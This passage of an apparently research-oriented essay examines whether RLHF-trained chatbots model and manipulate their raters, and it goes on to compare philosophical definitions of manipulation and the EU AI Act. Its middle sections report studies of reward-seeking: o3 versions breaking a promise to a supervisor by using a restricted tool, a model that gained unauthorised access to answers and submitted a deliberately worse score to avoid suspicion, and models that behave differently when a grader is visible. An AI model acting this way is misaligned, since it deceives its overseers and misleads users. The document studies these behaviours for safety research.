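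Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that keeps making near-optimal decisions under a wide range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. Their proof shows how an outsider could extract the model by observing where the agent's decisions switch as the environment changes.

For example, suppose novices approve only of a confident answer and experts only of a hesitant one. A chatbot gets no information about which kind of rater it has, and it picks the tone more likely to win approval. A researcher tells it that an expert will replace the usual rater with probability q, and gradually raises q. If novices usually make up a share p of raters, the chance of facing a novice is (1 − q) × p. The best tone changes from confident to hesitant when this chance falls to 50%. If the chatbot switches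 at q = 0.375, then p = 0.5/0.625, or 80%. The researcher has worked out the share of novices from the chatbot's behaviour alone, so the chatbot must have contained that information. A chatbot that performs well only with the usual raters could be using a fixed confident tone, so its success would show only that p is above 50%.

Ordinary RLHF does not meet the theorem's conditions. It trains on one mixture of prompts and raters and does not require the policy to do well with every other mixture. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the other variables that determine its success. The example satisfies this assumption because tone does not turn a novice into an expert. But the cases that matter most here violate it, because the answer wins approval by changing what the rater believes.

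*General agents need world models* (2025), a later paper by Richens, Abel and colleagues, allows actions that change the environment. It shows that an agent able to achieve a wide range of long, multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment, and that longer goals require more accurate predictions. The result does not cover agents that pursue only immediate goals. A policy that gives one answer and receives one rating is closer to such an agent, so its success is weak evidence that it models the rater. To find out whether it does, researchers need to look inside the system or intervene on what it has learned.

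### Finding user attributes inside a language model

Even before RLHF begins, representing the author helps a language model predict text, because an author's age, education and opinions affect which words come next. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could infer personal attributes such as location, income and sex from Reddit users' comments. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time.

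That experiment involved asking for guesses, so it doesn't show that a model makes them in ordinary conversation. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) looked for them in the internal activations of a 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Linear probes, which classify by a weighted sum of the activations, could identify a user's age group, gender, education and socioeconomic status during a conversation.

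A probe's success shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. Chen and colleagues therefore also changed the activations along directions they had learned in the same way. The model's answers changed to suit the attribute they had set, even though the user's words stayed the same. This is much better evidence, because it shows that something inside the model both varies with the user and affects the model's answers.

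A representation of someone's education still falls short of a model of the rater, because it doesn't predict what they will approve of. Adjusting to a reader's education can simply make an answer more useful. To show that a chatbot uses predicted approval, researchers would have to find a representation of the user's likely reaction and show that changing it alters the answer. But the finding does undermine the assumption that selection has to build a way of telling users apart. A language model entering RLHF already has information about its users, so selection only has to connect the distinctions it already makes with answers that earn approval.

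### Changing beliefs about the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed a model's beliefs about the grader that scores its outputs. This grader is automated, not a human rater. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. They accept that a model can consistently earn high reward without representing reward at all, so they test whether its behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change.

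The researchers fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that treated the grader's preference as an established fact. The documents described what the grader rewards but not how AI models respond, so that the model would have no behaviour to copy. The researchers did not state the preference in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test.

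Teaching the model only about the grader would have been ambiguous. If documents say that the grader likes a certain coding style and the model adopts it, the model may have inferred that users like it too. The researchers therefore made two copies of each model. One learned that the grader preferred style f while another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is

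gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the other authority prefers f.

A model that follows the grader's preference has a positive gap, one that follows the other authority's preference has a negative gap, and one that always writes in the same style has a gap of zero. As a check, the researchers trained three models, each to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

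They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They used three neutral style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users and leadership. Their preferences among the other authorities changed comparatively little.

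A second test examined honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and the task then turned out to be impossible without that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it had learned that the grader rewards completing the task | Broke its promise when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
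| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A fixed habit cannot explain the late version's result, because the task was the same and only the implanted belief differed. The late version was also more honest than the early one when it had learned that honesty was rewarded. A developer who tested it only under that belief would have concluded that training had improved its character.

It is less certain that the late version cared more about the grader. Its preference for the grader could have stayed constant but had a greater effect because the model had become better at connecting the documents with its current task. The steady gaps between other authorities don't rule out that explanation, because a model with no preference between two authorities would show no gap however well it remembered the documents. Højmark and colleagues report that recall of the implanted facts was low in some environments.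 They also limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested, and suggest that a model might think about graders in agentic work but rely on habits of pleasing people in ordinary chat.

The trend may not be general either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, and did not find the effect. This kind of training evidently doesn't always make a model measurably more responsive to its grader, though the two models and their training differ in too many ways to say why the results differ.

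Other evidence comes from what models write and do unprompted. In one test of a late version of o3, a user asked for a random odd number, while a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorised access to a task's correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In its stated reasoning, the model predicted how a reviewer would react and used that prediction to choose its output. Researchers picked these transcripts because they were striking, so they show that such reasoning occurs but not how often.

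Models can also reason about graders without writing it down. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in Claude Opus 4.8's activations in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing an internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. A claim about human raters would need this kind of intervention, though here again the grader was part of a training environment.

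*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' summary, warns against inferring a model's beliefs from cheating alone. A model that always marks difficult tests as "skip" may be following a narrow rule it learned in training, without reasoning about its grader. Cheating can also be absent in a model that does reason about its grader, which may behave perfectly while it believes good behaviour earns reward.

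### A visible grader as a trigger

An experiment at Anthropic shows something between sensitivity to cues and beliefs about a grader. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the most exploitable environments they could find. The model cheated readily on benchmarks, but when ordinary users asked for help with something dangerous, it refused as reliably as the normal model. It became willing to help when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible. *RL creates split personas* likewise describes a model that appears aligned when no grader is salient but is unusually alert to graders and evaluations.

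If a model behaves differently when it sees signs of grading, it must be distinguishing graded tasks from others. This doesn't show that it predicts what each grader wants, because the signs could trigger habits that were rewarded in training. A researcher could test this by keeping the grader visible and changing only what it rewards. Habits would stay the same, whereas behaviour based on beliefs about the grader would change to match the new rewards.

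Human raters may be harder to predict than the graders in these experiments. Astral Codex Ten reports that John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, suggested that models learn different things from graders they can hack outright than from fuzzier ones they can only flatter or game. If a model treats people more like the fuzzier kind, its misbehaviour with them should be subtler. A vague standard also makes it harder to predict exactly what will earn approval, so doing the task well may be the easier way to earn it.

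### Why varied training favours general strategies

If a model sometimes reasons about what the grader wants, and scores better when it does, selection can make that reasoning more common, just as it does a confident tone. How quickly this happens depends partly on the training environments.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Those pressures are likely to depend on how varied the training is. For a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training should favour strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

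When training environments vary, a narrow trick gets less practice, while a general strategy can carry over from one environment to another. *Physics of RL*, a post, includes this transfer in its toy model of training. In that model, a system can eventually perform perfectly with or without reasoning about the grader, so which approach develops depends on how fast the system learns each.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose that in any one environment, a trick specific to it gains weight ten times as fast as the strategy of working out what the grader checks. But a fifth of what the general strategy gains in one environment carries over to each of the others. If training divides its time equally among K environments, the general strategy's growth relative to each trick's is

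0.1 × [1 + 0.2 × (K − 1)].

With ten environments, the general strategy grows at 28% of the rate of each trick. Their growth rates are equal at 46 environments, and with 100 the general strategy grows about twice as fast as each trick.

However, variety doesn't necessarily favour a model of the rater. If nearly all raters give extra approval to a confident tone, a system can gain approval across tasks by sounding confident, without predicting what each rater wants. Being correct also works across many tasks. Modelling the rater has an advantage only when raters want different things and the prompt contains clues to what they want. Collecting ratings from a more diverse group may therefore weaken some fixed habits but make the system more sensitive to users, especially if the raters write the prompts themselves.

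### When selection stops being blind

The psychologist Donald Campbell popularised the phrase "blind variation and selective retention" in a 1960 paper on creative thought. Variation is blind in his sense when whatever produces the attempts has no advance information about which will succeed. The rule for keeping attempts can be equally mechanical whether or not the variation is blind.

The robot hand in front of the ball fits Campbell's description well, because the policy began with random movements and had no information about the camera or the people watching. Language models fit it less well from the start. Their training text is full of attempts to please and persuade, so some of their answers already suit their readers better than chance. "Blind" still reasonably describes the spread of a habit that a model uses with everyone, such as a confident tone. The word is misleading for a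 policy that adjusts its tactics to the user, even if training found those adjustments by trial and error, because information about the user now helps determine the policy's answers.

The description does not fit at all when a system gives an answer because it predicts that the answer will win approval. The late version of o3 came close to doing this on the honesty test. New information about the grader changed its behaviour without any further trial and reward to select the change.

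Researchers could adapt that experiment to human approval. They would train one copy of a chatbot on invented documents in which its raters reward warm praise and its users want blunt criticism, and another copy on documents in which the preferences are reversed. Both copies would then comment on the same essays. If each copy gave the kind of answer its raters supposedly reward, rather than the kind its users want, the chatbot would be acting on a model of its raters. If both copies were equally flattering, the researchers would need to ask each one what its raters reward, to check that it had learned this from the documents, before concluding that the flattery was a habit.

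## Deciding whether to call it manipulation

Experiments can show whether an output sways raters and whether the system uses information about them. Whether to call the result manipulation also depends on what the word means. The word usually implies blame, so a developer risks making a false accusation by using it loosely or excusing a harmful product by avoiding it.

Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) surveys the competing definitions of manipulation. Philosophers typically distinguish it from both coercion and rational persuasion. The tactics in between include charm, guilt trips and nagging, and it is hard to find one feature they all share.

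### Hidden influence and trickery

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that a person doesn't notice and couldn't easily notice. They also require the manipulator to act intentionally. The best argument for their account is that people can decide whether to accept an influence only if they know about it. A rater who realises that an answer is flattering, for example, can discount the praise.

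The main objection is that some manipulation is obvious. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor its purpose, and the target of a guilt trip often knows what is happening.

Noggle's own 1996 account treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. The manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. The account fits flattery well, because unearned praise produces pride that doesn't suit the situation, and it explains why flattery and lying seem related.

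But peer pressure can work without giving anyone a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, adds the example of a politician who gives good arguments for protecting the environment but cares only about winning votes. Klenk thinks the politician manipulates the voters, even though they respond reasonably to the arguments.

### Influence that subverts reasoning

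Another approach starts from what happens to the person being influenced. Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions", which doesn't mention intention. This approach appeals to anyone who wants to protect raters, because a rater who believes a wrong date due to a confident tone is equally mistaken whether or not anyone planned the tone.

It is hard to say which influences subvert reasoning. If manipulation has to bypass reasoning completely, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, very little qualifies. A confident tone would not count, because raters treat it as evidence. But if every non-rational influence is manipulation, then graphic pictures of the damage smoking does and dressing well for an interview count too.

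Several philosophers look for a middle position, in which manipulation makes a person's deliberation worse. In the versions Noggle quotes from Jason Hanna, Moti Gorin and Massimo Renzo, the manipulator does this intentionally or deliberately. That condition excludes cases such as a misprinted timetable, which can worsen passengers' deliberation without anyone intending it.

### Indifference to good reasons

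Klenk argues that manipulators are negligent. They choose a way of influencing someone without caring whether it helps that person see good reasons. To avoid manipulating, an influencer has to meet two conditions:

1. If the method had not revealed reasons to the person, the influencer would have chosen another method.
2. The chosen method would reveal reasons to the person.

The politician fails the first condition because they would have used bad arguments if those had won more votes. The account also covers nagging and guilt trips, and it allows for unplanned manipulation, as when people sulk or charm their way to what they want without meaning to. Klenk compares manipulation with what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called "bullshit", which is speech by someone who does not care whether it is true.

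The second condition is a problem because, read literally, it classes a sincere teacher as a manipulator when the explanation only confuses the student. Klenk also admits that the idea of revealing reasons needs more work. The account counts some of what lovers and parents do as manipulation. Klenk accepts this because, on this view, manipulation isn't always wrong.

Selection for approval fits Klenk's first condition surprisingly well. A developer can test this by replacing the reasons in a winning answer with irrelevant ones while keeping its tone. If the answer still wins, it was not selected for its reasons. But Klenk is writing about people, who could have cared about reasons and didn't. A selection process cannot care about reasons, so the charge of negligence has to fall on whoever set it up.

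### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines four possible components of manipulation separately and describes the difficulties with each, without settling on one definition.

A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward in training. An incentive is not enough for manipulation, because the system may never learn to exploit it. An incentive isn't strictly necessary either, since a system with random initial settings could produce manipulative text by chance.

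Intent here means that we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This implies nothing about the system's moral status. A definition of manipulation that leaves out intent will include a harmful trick that a system tried once while exploring at random, which seems more like an accident. But including intent requires measuring it, and researchers have not agreed how.

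Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. It is unclear what they must be unaware of for the influence to count as covert. A user may know that a company trained a chatbot on people's ratings, yet not notice that its latest answer is flattering. Asking users whether they felt influenced may not help, because the question can prompt them to say they did.

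Judging harm means comparing what happened with what would otherwise have happened. For a system that recommends posts, the alternative might be random posts, posts in date order or no platform. For flattery, it might be a neutral comment, a harsh one or silence. A definition of manipulation that left out harm and counted all intentional influence would include a program that orders maths exercises to help students learn.

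This approach lets a developer report good evidence of an incentive without implying anything about intent, but it often leaves open whether to call the behaviour manipulation. Carroll and colleagues do lean towards requiring covertness. They regard people who know about an influence as persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, use incentive, intent and covertness to interpret a draft of the Act, but warn against relying too heavily on covertness because of cases like guilt trips.

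### A control incentive on a small graph

Of these ingredients, incentive has the clearest formal treatment. Everitt and colleagues draw causal influence diagrams, which show an agent's decision, the things it can affect and the utility that training optimises. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it can change its utility by changing that variable. For a rated answer, the smallest useful diagram is:

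answer → rater's state → approval

The rater's state is what the rater believes and feels. In *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues infer the incentive to influence this state from a graph like this one, because the state lies on the path from the answer to the approval. The incentive therefore exists even when the interaction consists of one answer and one rating.

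Suppose a rater believes a hesitant answer 50% of the time and a confident version of it 80% of the time. The rater approves of 90% of the answers they believe and 20% of those they don't. The approval rates are then

hesitant: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 55%

confident: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76%.

Sounding confident raises approval by 21 percentage points, entirely by changing what the rater believes. If a program checked the answer and gave the approval instead, the rater's beliefs would no longer affect the reward, so there would be no incentive to change them.

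The graph shows that a route to higher approval exists, but not how much a system could gain from it or whether the system uses it. It also doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. A clear proof that raised the rater's belief from 50% to 80% would gain the same 21 points in the same way.

One possible remedy is to give the rater an AI adviser that points out mistakes. If the adviser reduced belief in the confident version from 80% to 60%, confidence would gain only 7 points. But Ward and colleagues point out that the incentive would remain, because the answer would still affect approval through the rater's state. The system would also have an incentive to deceive the adviser.

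A more direct remedy is a path-specific objective, which excludes any gain that comes through the rater's state. Training scores each answer as if the rater had read some baseline answer instead. If the hesitant answer is the baseline, belief stays at 50% and both versions score 55%, so training doesn't favour the confident one, but the clear proof gains nothing either. A more detailed graph could separate what the rater learned from how assured the answer sounded, but the developer would need to know how much each contributed.

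### Testing for intent

A system can have an incentive to manipulate without acting on it, so an accusation of intentional manipulation needs more evidence than the incentive alone. Carroll and colleagues describe Henry Ashton's definition of intent, which draws on criminal law. Under this definition, a system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. Foresight is hard to establish for a language model, because any model of the world it has is implicit and difficult to inspect.

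A behavioural test avoids some of this difficulty. Carroll and colleagues suggest building on a definition of agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions had different effects. One such test is to change what a chatbot believes its raters reward and see whether it still flatters them.

Researchers could also guarantee the rating. If a flattering chatbot has learned that a user's top rating is final, it no longer needs flattery to earn it. If it kept praising the user, that would suggest a habit or some other aim, such as comforting them.

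Even a clear change in behaviour would show only that the chatbot seeks approval, which it could do by giving good answers. To show that it intends to mislead, researchers would need evidence that it still chose the flattering answer when it had the information to recognise that a candid one was more accurate.

### What EU law requires

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has prohibited some manipulation by AI since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. It covers marketing or using AI systems that deploy subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes significant harm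 or is reasonably likely to. Companies risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The word "purposefully" seems to require a purpose, but "effect" seems to make one unnecessary. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, largely resolve this in favour of effects. Under them, the ban also covers systems that manipulate people without any human intending it. One of their examples is a system that learns manipulative techniques because these can "game" reinforcement learning from human feedback. The objective may even be implicit and belong to the system itself.

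This doesn't make every output that sways the rater illegal. In its guidelines, the European Commission excludes manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", provided that the company has taken suitable precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely. It treats chatbots' factual errors similarly if the company warns users, builds in safeguards and keeps the system out of sensitive areas such as health. The guidelines set no threshold for how common a behaviour can be and still count as incidental, but a developer who had watched flattery rise throughout training would find it hard to defend calling it incidental.

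The effect on a person's decision must also be more than minor, and there must be a plausible causal link between the technique, the decision and the harm. Whether the harm is significant depends on its severity, how many people it affects, how long it lasts and how vulnerable they are. Regulators also consider whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm. They usually ask how an average member of the affected group would respond, but they can consider particular individuals when a system tailors its influence. If they could consider only the average member, they could overlook a chatbot like the one that encouraged only the vulnerable 2% of its simulated users.

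A mistaken thumbs-up hardly harms the person who gives it, so the EU AI Act's ban is unlikely to protect people merely as raters, but it becomes relevant when they act on an answer. The guidelines describe a well-being chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities and leads some to exercise dangerously. The ban would apply even if the company meant only to help. Paid annotators have less protection because the Act does not cover development before a product's release, as Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) notes.

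Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that the law will miss harm that builds up slowly, such as when a chatbot reinforces someone's despair over months of conversations that each seem insignificant. But the Act's explanatory text, on the European Commission's *Recital 29* page, includes harm that accumulates over time. Krook's worry is more convincing as a point about proof, since it would be hard to show which of many mild messages changed a person's decision. The Commission's guidelines don't finally settle such questions, because they are non-binding and authoritative interpretation belongs to the EU's Court of Justice (European Commission, *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*).

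### Persuasion that gives good reasons

A correct proof can change a rater's mind and earn approval without being manipulative. The European Commission describes persuasion as open about its aims, accurate, and helpful to people who want to evaluate the information for themselves. But accurate statements can still manipulate, as in Carroll and colleagues' example of someone who keeps a traveller off a plane by mentioning real, recent crashes.

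A more useful question is whether the influence depends on the reasons being good. A researcher can test this by replacing a sound argument with an unsound one that is equally fluent and confident. If raters find both equally convincing, the quality of the reasoning made no difference to them.

Another test is to tell raters what affected their judgment and see whether it gives them a reason to reconsider. A rater who accepted a date because the answer sounded sure of it would have a reason, but one who accepted a proof because each step followed would not. This test would miss guilt trips, which can still work on raters who know about them, but it suits most of the features that sway raters.

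An answer may persuade an expert because its argument is sound, yet merely sway a novice because it is well written. When developers select for approval from raters who cannot follow the arguments, they may therefore get sound answers that those raters approved for their style. This does little damage until the model produces a wrong answer that is equally well written, which the same raters may also approve.

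### Verdicts on three cases

The accounts differ most clearly when we apply them to particular cases. In the table, the confident error is a wrong answer that best-of-N returned because a rater who couldn't check it liked its tone. The habitual flatterer is a model that learned in training to overpraise everyone. The selective flatterer overpraises only the users who reward it. Nobody at the developer wanted any of these results.

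| Account | Confident error | Habitual flatterer | Selective flatterer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | No | Only if it flatters in order to win approval |
| Trickery | No | No | Only if it aims to create unearned pride or false belief |
| Subverted reasoning | Borderline | Yes, for users who trust the praise | Yes, for users who trust the praise |
| Klenk's negligence | Yes, if the developer is indifferent to reasons | Yes, if the developer is indifferent to reasons | Yes, if the developer or the model is indifferent to reasons |
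| Carroll's four ingredients | Covert, but no incentive from training and no sign of intent | Incentive, but no sign of intent | Incentive, with intent uncertain |
| Article 5(1)(a) | Unlikely | Only if significant harm is likely | Only if significant harm is likely |

**The confident error.** Best-of-N compares scores and has no aims, so accounts of manipulation that require intention do not apply to this filter. The model that wrote the answer may have been trying to convince someone, but the filter's choice is not evidence of that. The rater reasoned from the confident tone, which is often a reliable clue, so it is doubtful that the tone subverted their reasoning. Under Klenk's account, the developer is at fault if they would have used the filter whether or not it picked answers on good grounds. Carroll and colleagues define an incentive by the reward in training, so their definition does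 not cover best-of-N, which involves no training. The harm depends on the question, since a wrong dose of medicine may matter more than a wrong date. Legally, the case resembles an ordinary factual error, for which the guidelines make allowances outside sensitive areas.

**The habitual flatterer.** Training did give this model an incentive to flatter, but a model that praises everyone, whatever the effect, shows no sign of praising them for a purpose. Users who notice the habit can discount the praise, but those who take it as an honest assessment have a worse basis for their decisions. A developer who would have kept any style that raised ratings is indifferent in Klenk's sense. Whether the law applies depends mostly on what the model praises, since excessive enthusiasm for a poem is unlikely to cause significant harm, but enthusiasm for a dangerous diet could.

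**The selective flatterer.** This case looks most like a deliberate tactic, but training can attach flattery to certain kinds of user without the model predicting anyone's reaction. If the flattery stopped once a good rating was guaranteed, that would be evidence that the model was seeking approval. Under the hidden-influence account, the flattery would then be manipulation, provided the users were unaware of it. Under the trickery account, seeking approval would not be enough, because a model can do that without aiming to give anyone an unsuitable belief or emotion. Under an account based only on subverted reasoning, the two flatterers are alike, since targeting doesn't change how the praise affects the person who receives it. Targeting would help a regulator argue that the behaviour was more than incidental, but the regulator would still have to show that significant harm was likely.

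### Who is responsible when the model has no aim

On accounts of manipulation that require intention, the confident error and the habitual flattery can mislead people without anyone manipulating them. We could still call the model a manipulator in the sense that biologists apply to orchids that trick insects into pollinating them, but that sense implies no blame. Blaming the model would also not change the selection that produced its behaviour.

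The developer is a better candidate for the term "manipulator", because they chose approval as the target and can stop the selection. How far the term fits depends on what they knew. A developer with no reason to suspect a problem has made a mistake, but one who has measured the effect and continues for the sake of the ratings is closer to manipulating people. Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who argues that people can manipulate others without being aware of any intent to do so, as long as they intend to achieve some aim and are reckless about how they achieve it.

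A developer might reply that they wanted useful answers and only tolerated the flattery. This defence is reasonable if ratings are the best evidence available and the developer is working to reduce the ratings' faults. It is much weaker if the developer rejects a practical alternative because users like being flattered. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering update to GPT-4o within days of the release. If it had recognised the problem and kept the update because it was popular, the case for calling OpenAI a manipulator would have been far stronger, even though the model's answers would have been the same.

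Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for the safety of their systems even if we attribute intent to those systems. The AI Act likewise places its duties on the companies that provide and use AI. According to its explanatory text, they can breach it without intending significant harm, though factors outside their control that they could not reasonably have foreseen may excuse them. This avoids a problem Krook raises, that it may be impossible to prove an AI system had criminal intent.

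Sometimes nobody will have manipulated the rater. A developer may have taken reasonable care and still failed to predict that a harmless-looking feature would sway people. They should fix the problem anyway, just as a carmaker should recall cars with a fault nobody could have foreseen. But developers can no longer use this excuse for the best-known features. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers overlook errors in assertive answers, so a developer who trains on such ratings without checking for the problem cannot easily call the result unforeseeable.
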